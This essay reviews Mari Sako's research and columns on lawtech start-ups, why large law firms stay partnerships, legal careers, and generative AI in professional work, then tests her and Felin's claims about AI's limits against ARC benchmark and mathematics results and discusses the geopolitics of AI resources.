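Start-ups founded only by coders grew fastest, and those founded only by lawyers grew slowest. The all-coder teams created 57 jobs on average, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "need outside help" to maximise lawtech start-ups*. Start-ups also grew faster where more founders shared a university or former employer.

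Sako said the research pointed to lawyers' choice of market as the reason for this, though some people might attribute it to their caution. Lawyers tended to build products for lawyers, whereas a coder's product might also sell to banks or marketing departments. One founder with a doctorate in physics said his platform could work in any industry. A retired managing partner told the researchers that he could not be bothered to look for outside investors.

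The comparison cannot isolate the effect of knowing how to code. Coders were most common among founders in San Francisco, where technology investors are also plentiful. Sako, Qian and colleagues (2021) showed in *Mapping Technology Startup Ecosystems* that fintech start-ups were larger than lawtech ones in both American locations. A team made up only of lawyers is more likely to be in lawtech. Fast growth is also a poor measure of success for founders who did not want it.

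### Why large law firms remain partnerships

The Legal Services Act 2007 allowed alternative business structures (ABSs) in England and Wales, which are law firms that non-lawyers may co-own and co-manage. Most American states forbid this. English firms could therefore adopt another structure if partnership made it hard to build multidisciplinary teams. By February 2021 there were 1,163 ABSs, compared with more than 10,000 law firms in total, but most of the law firms that had converted were very small and served individuals. Sako said that Clifford Chance, Linklaters and Freshfields were not even considering conversion.

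The interviews pointed to a shortage of specialists at large law firms, rather than the shortage of money for technology that critics had blamed on lawyer-only ownership. The firms could borrow what they needed, but they struggled to recruit data scientists, who had no prospect of becoming partners. An innovation officer at one firm said that young software talent normally did not want to join a law firm. Companies' legal departments could put together a mixed team more easily, but had to fight for money because managers saw them as a cost.

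Armour and colleagues doubted that inertia could still explain, after a decade, why the large firms did not share ownership with the people they needed. Successful lawyers can easily move to a rival, and a share of the profits gives them a reason to stay. If AI makes these lawyers more productive, and so more valuable, a firm that mainly sells advice has even more reason to remain a partnership. This is plausible, but the interviews cannot rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the partners would have to vote to give up some of their own control and profits.

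Firms that had failed with AI, or never tried it, declined to take part in the study. All but one of the participating law firms were partnerships, so partnership does not prevent a firm from using AI. The authors claim only that partnership adds to the cost of using it.

Sako predicted that firms that only consume AI would stay partnerships, while those that wanted to produce AI-enabled services would become ABSs. DWF, a British law firm, had already gone further by selling shares on the London stock market in 2019, but a private equity firm bought it and took it off the market in 2023.

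By 2026 new firms were doing much of the experimenting. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Enabled Firms' Unbundled Offerings to Split the Legal Market* (2026) described technology companies that were building law firms from scratch to take high-volume work from established ones. One of them, Norm AI, raised $50 million from the investment company Blackstone and launched a law firm, according to LawNext's *The New Physics of Legal Tech*. Some of the new firms are ABSs and others have a traditional structure, which only partly supports Sako's prediction. Money may also matter more than it did in 2020. Bloomberg Law asked whether partners who expect their profits every year will invest enough to keep up.

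### Careers, and a reply from Japan

Sako described three ways in which legal careers might develop over the next 20 to 30 years. In the first, lawyers still rise from associate to partner, and data scientists and project managers remain support staff. In the second, which she calls incorporation, the profession takes in the new skills, and some lawyers become lawyer-coders or lawyer-managers. In the third, which she calls professional fragmentation, legal engineering and legal operations become separate occupations that people can enter without a licence to practise law.

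Armour and colleagues thought fragmentation quite plausible if the rules on who may practise law change slowly, and there was some early evidence for it. Only 11 per cent of in-house lawyers and 27 per cent of those in law firms said they would rather work with lawyer-coders than with technologists who were not lawyers. Sako and Parnham (2021), in *Technology and Innovation in Legal Services*, found that employers asked for lawtech skills in 1 to 2 per cent of British job advertisements for lawyers, compared with 5 to 15 per cent of those for other legal jobs. But a few years of advertisements are weak evidence for a forecast of 20 or 30 years, and all of them predate generative AI.

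Masakazu Iwakura, a senior partner at the Tokyo law firm TMI Associates, replied to Sako's talk. He agreed with her main points but said that Japan was far behind. Around 98 per cent of Japanese law firms had ten lawyers or fewer, and the small and medium-sized ones had not engaged with AI. The five largest firms were adopting it slowly, partly through separate companies, such as MNTSQ, which Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu had helped launch. Developers also had little data, because Japan published fewer court decisions and merger contracts than the United States.

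Iwakura expected MDTs to appear mainly inside ordinary companies. Sako thought Japan might even have an advantage there. Most people in Japanese companies' legal departments are not qualified lawyers, so a data scientist might fit in more easily than at a London law firm.

### Corporate and individual clients

Sako said that her analysis applied best to legal work for corporations. A large company has its own lawyers, while a person buying a house or making a will usually knows little law. Individual clients' share of law firms' revenue in England and Wales fell from around 50 per cent in 1997–98 to 20 per cent in 2016–17.

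For firms that serve individuals, money matters at least as much as people. Sako and Parnham surveyed 891 firms for the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. Among those that used legal technology or planned to, 58 per cent named lack of money as a barrier, 50 per cent lack of expertise and 45 per cent regulation. All three barriers were worse for firms with individual or small business clients. Start-ups that served this part of the market received only 3.2 per cent of lawtech funding.

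Armour and Sako had expected large organisations to lead in adopting AI, since only they had enough data and repeated work to justify training a system. Generative AI comes already trained, which removes much of the cost of training. In 2025 small law firms were twice as likely as larger ones to rely heavily on AI, according to Legal Futures' *AI use gaining ground rapidly across legal profession*.

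Sako thought corporate clients would probably always want a trusted lawyer to interpret what the software produced. People with a fairly simple question about a house sale or a will might eventually manage without one, though she doubted the technology was ready. In 2026, Legal Futures' *Half of clients think AI can replace solicitors* reported on a poll, commissioned by a lawtech company, of 1,000 people who had recently used a solicitor for matters such as wills, house sales or divorce. Half believed AI could replace a solicitor, though most of these thought it could do so only for routine matters.

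## Generative AI and the limits of machine judgement

Sako's columns for *Communications of the ACM* cover doctors, accountants, data scientists and other professionals as well as lawyers. They are short opinion pieces that rely mostly on other people's research, so they make bolder claims than her own studies, and some have dated faster.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Professional Work*, Sako (2020) asked why forecasts of the share of jobs that could be automated ranged from 9 to 96 per cent. Much of the variation came from how forecasters combined tasks into jobs. If software can do half of an accountant's tasks, one forecaster may count the job as lost and another as safe. Sako also warned against what Richard and Daniel Susskind call the AI fallacy, the belief that a machine can match an expert only by copying how the expert thinks.

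Sako did not think technology alone would decide who does what. Only licensed doctors may practise medicine, so doctors will probably go on overseeing the work even if machines do more of it. AI also creates new tasks, such as training the systems, explaining their results and making sure they run as intended. She left open which professions would take on these tasks. In a 2023 column, she pointed out that people were building AI to manage contracts but giving too little attention to the contracts under which companies buy AI tools and data.

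### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

In April 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT became available, Sako examined its effects in *How Generative AI Fits into Knowledge Work*. She used a scheme from the American sociologist Andrew Abbott, who wrote in 1988 that professionals diagnose a problem, reason about it (a step he called "inference") and treat it.

A doctor questions and tests a patient (diagnosis), uses medical knowledge to work out how the illness is likely to develop (inference), and prescribes medicine or operates (treatment). A lawyer handling a court case gathers the relevant facts, works out the best way to argue the case, and represents the client in court.

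Inference depends partly on tacit knowledge, such as what a doctor learns by seeing many patients. Abbott thought professionals needed it most where the link between diagnosis and treatment is obscure. If everyone knows how to treat a problem once it is diagnosed, the client needs a professional less.

According to Sako, earlier AI affected all three parts of the work but mainly diagnosis, such as examining medical scans or looking for problems in a company's contracts. Generative AI can also draft contracts, support doctors' decisions about treatment and write code for data scientists. She expected some of the parts to merge. For example, software that flags a likely breach of tax law can also help prevent it, and a patient can ask a chatbot what is wrong and what to do about it in the same conversation.

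The claim about inference had the least support at the time. Sako's main evidence of the models' abilities was that they passed medical, law and business school exams, and she herself called this a matter of accuracy. Unlike most exam questions, a client's problem often comes without the relevant facts or a known answer.

### Juniors, quality and reliance

Sako did not know whether AI would speed up the training of junior professionals or let them skip the mistakes from which people learn. She cited a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond as evidence that less experienced professionals gain more from AI's recommendations, but its subjects were customer support agents, who are not spending years preparing for a senior role. A junior lawyer who produces better work with AI may or may not be learning to judge that work.

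Since then, a more basic worry has been whether employers will hire juniors at all. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations had fared better. In a 2026 opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft warned that software engineering would run out of experienced engineers if companies stopped hiring beginners. The payroll records cannot prove that AI caused the fall, but a profession that trains people on the job does need to keep hiring beginners.

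Quality is difficult to measure because accuracy is only part of it. A summary of a contract may contain no errors and still omit an important clause. Sako noted that many professionals saw generative AI as a source of inaccuracy. Most lawyers have since adopted it, which suggests that they find it useful but does not show whether it has improved their work.

Professionals can also rely on AI too little or too much. Sako cited evidence that experienced people ignore a system's recommendations when they think it is not accurate enough, and that people make less effort when the system is very good. Of the two studies she cited for the loss of effort, one was about recruiters, and the other tested the security of code written with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming tool, rather than how hard the programmers worked.

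She concluded that people and AI together might perform best if the AI is less good than engineers could make it. This can be true, but only within limits. Suppose a system is right 90 times in 100, and its mistakes keep a reviewer alert enough to catch half of them. Together they get 95 cases right. A system that is right 97 times in 100 does better even if the reviewer catches none of its mistakes. As AI improves, it becomes harder to justify holding it back for this reason.

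A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, suggests another danger, which is that using AI may erode doctors' own skills. Before their clinics introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. But if the doctors had lost some skill, better AI would not solve the problem, because the drop was in examinations they did without it.

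### Counter-to-data reasoning

In April 2025 Sako and Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar, published *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*. They were replying to people such as Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who argued in their book *Noise* that mechanical prediction is better than human judgement, even for one-off decisions. Felin and Sako agreed that AI does better where problems are well defined and data are plentiful. Their argument about other decisions has four steps:

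1. AI learns from past data, and its output depends on those data.
2. AI therefore cannot produce anything that goes well beyond its data.
3. Many of the most consequential decisions require people to go against the existing data, or to act before there are any.
4. People therefore keep the advantage in such decisions.

Felin and Sako use the term "counter-to-data reasoning" for what people do in these cases. Someone holds a belief that existing data do not support, works out what would make it come true, and runs experiments that create new data. Felin and Sako compare this with science, where researchers use a theory to decide which data to look for.

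Their example is Airbnb. Investors and hotel experts dismissed the founders' idea that travellers would stay in strangers' homes. The founders believed it would work if they could match guests with hosts efficiently and get strangers to trust each other, perhaps through ratings. They then had to experiment to produce the evidence.

Felin and Sako relied mainly on puzzles to show that AI cannot go far beyond its data. In one, the letters b and u swap places in the alphabet, and the solver must work out what "q r s t" becomes if "a u c d" becomes "a u c e". People easily see that the answer is "q r s b", because b now follows t. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, often got such puzzles wrong. Another puzzle is how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four brothers and one sister. The answer is two, since Alice is also his sister, but many models said one.

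They also cited the ARC test, designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet keeps the test puzzles off the internet so that AI systems cannot learn them in advance. Felin and Sako wrote that people still did much better than any algorithm, including OpenAI's o3 model, and concluded that AI fails at novel tasks that even children can do.

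### The ARC results

The o3 result already gave Felin and Sako less support than they suggested. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that a preview version scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. The two people who tried the original private test still did better, scoring 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But Chollet also wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks that were new to it, which Felin and Sako said AI could not do. He added that it still failed some very easy puzzles, and OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training set.

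The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, the month of the column, did much worse. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41 or 53 per cent, depending on how much reasoning it did, and less than 3 per cent on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. At least two people with no special training had solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. So when the column appeared, there was a good case that people were much better at such tasks.

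That case has since collapsed. The last column of this table comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | o3 preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% or 87.5% | 41% or 53% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Not yet released | Under 3% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Not yet released | Not yet released | 100% |

Small teams have caught up too. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in December 2026 four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize, and the winner scored 91.25 per cent.

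ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two leading models scored under 1 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but it scored only 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward its notes but not its earlier reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting, and with its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

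### Beyond past data

Mathematics provides even stronger evidence against the claim that AI cannot go well beyond its data, because AI systems have found proofs that did not previously exist and so could not have been memorised. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof that month of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".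 The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Felin and Sako accept that AI can recombine what it has learned, so they might reply that these proofs only recombine known mathematics. But human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known methods. Being restricted to recombination does not limit AI much if recombination can settle a question that people could not answer for more than 160 years.

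AI's output can depend on its data without staying close to them, and it was a mistake to assume otherwise. A calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, even though its answer depends entirely on its program and what someone types in.

AI can also collect new data. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra, which had tools for running code, wrote programs to model how guards and patrols moved and checked its predictions against what happened. This is a simple form of the reasoning and experiment that Felin and Sako said machines could not take over. Sako's 2020 warning about the AI fallacy also applies here. Even if AI starts from data and people start from theories, as the 2025 column says, AI may reach the same result in a different way.

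### Decisions that nobody can check in advance

The claim that important decisions often go against the data has held up better. Felin and Sako cited a study in which venture capital investors who used machine learning and similar tools tended to choose start-ups that resembled earlier ones. These start-ups were less innovative and less likely to have a major success, such as a stock market listing. In another study, disagreement among expert judges was the best predictor of a start-up's eventual success. Both studies suggest that the next big success may not closely resemble the last one. But the study of investors dates from early 2023, so it offers little evidence about current AI.

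Airbnb is weaker evidence, because Felin and Sako chose a company that succeeded. Many founders believe in ideas that the data do not support, and many of them are wrong. Felin and Sako do not explain how to tell beforehand which of them are right. Airbnb's founders also had more evidence than the column suggests. Owners had been letting holiday homes to strangers through the website VRBO since 1995, and travellers had been sleeping on strangers' sofas through Couchsurfing since 2004.

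The best defence of Felin and Sako's conclusion is that some results are much easier to check than others. A computer can check a proof, and an ARC puzzle has a right answer. AI can therefore make many attempts and keep the one that works, and developers can use the results to train it. But nobody can check in advance whether a new kind of company will succeed. The founders find out years later, from a single attempt, and luck plays a large part.

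ARC Prize has a similar reservation about its own test, whose games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Much professional advice is open-ended in this sense, since clients often cannot tell even afterwards whether it was good.

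This gives some reason to expect AI to improve more slowly at strategy than at mathematics. It doesn't show that people are better at strategy, since founders and investors also have to learn from late and unreliable results, and human experts dismissed Airbnb. A fair test would be to have current AI systems and experienced investors choose among the same new start-ups, then compare how their choices had done after several years.

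### Geopolitics and the resources for AI

In 2026 Sako turned from what AI can do to who can get the resources to build it. In "The Importance of Geopolitics in AI Development", published in the April issue of *Communications of the ACM*, she argued that AI, although digital, depends on physical resources such as chips, the raw materials for making them, and electricity for data centres. Governments can therefore use trade policy to hold back a rival's AI, as the United States did by denying China Nvidia's most advanced chips. Scholars call this use of economic policy for national ends geoeconomics.

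Private companies play an unusually large part in this rivalry. In 2024 private investors put over $109 billion into AI in the United States, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence. Partly for this reason, Sako saw only limited value in comparing AI with the nuclear arms race, in which states controlled the weapons. Companies also find it hard to stay neutral. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China was going to win the AI race, and the next day said China was nanoseconds behind the United States. Sako advised readers to ask what a company stands to gain from such statements in sales and in influence over policy.

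Sako thought it too simple to call China's AI state-led and America's market-led. Private Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete on low cost and practical uses, and many let anyone download their models. They do this for business reasons, because it spreads their products quickly, but she thought it also made the technology easier for the Chinese state to supervise.

Some of the evidence Sako cited is old. A study that put the United States ahead in talent, research, development and hardware, and China ahead in adoption and data, dates from 2019, with an update in 2021. It used broadband subscriptions and mobile payments to estimate how widely people had adopted AI.

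The column contains little history, although its subtitle mentions learning from "past geopolitical tensions". Sako traces the use of trade policy for national security back to Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, and then discusses nuclear weapons, but she does not examine any particular trade dispute. The conflict between the United States and Japan over semiconductors, which led to an agreement in 1986, would have been an obvious choice for someone who has studied Japanese electronics companies. Because Japan was an American ally, this example might also have helped her separate commercial rivalry from fears about military security.
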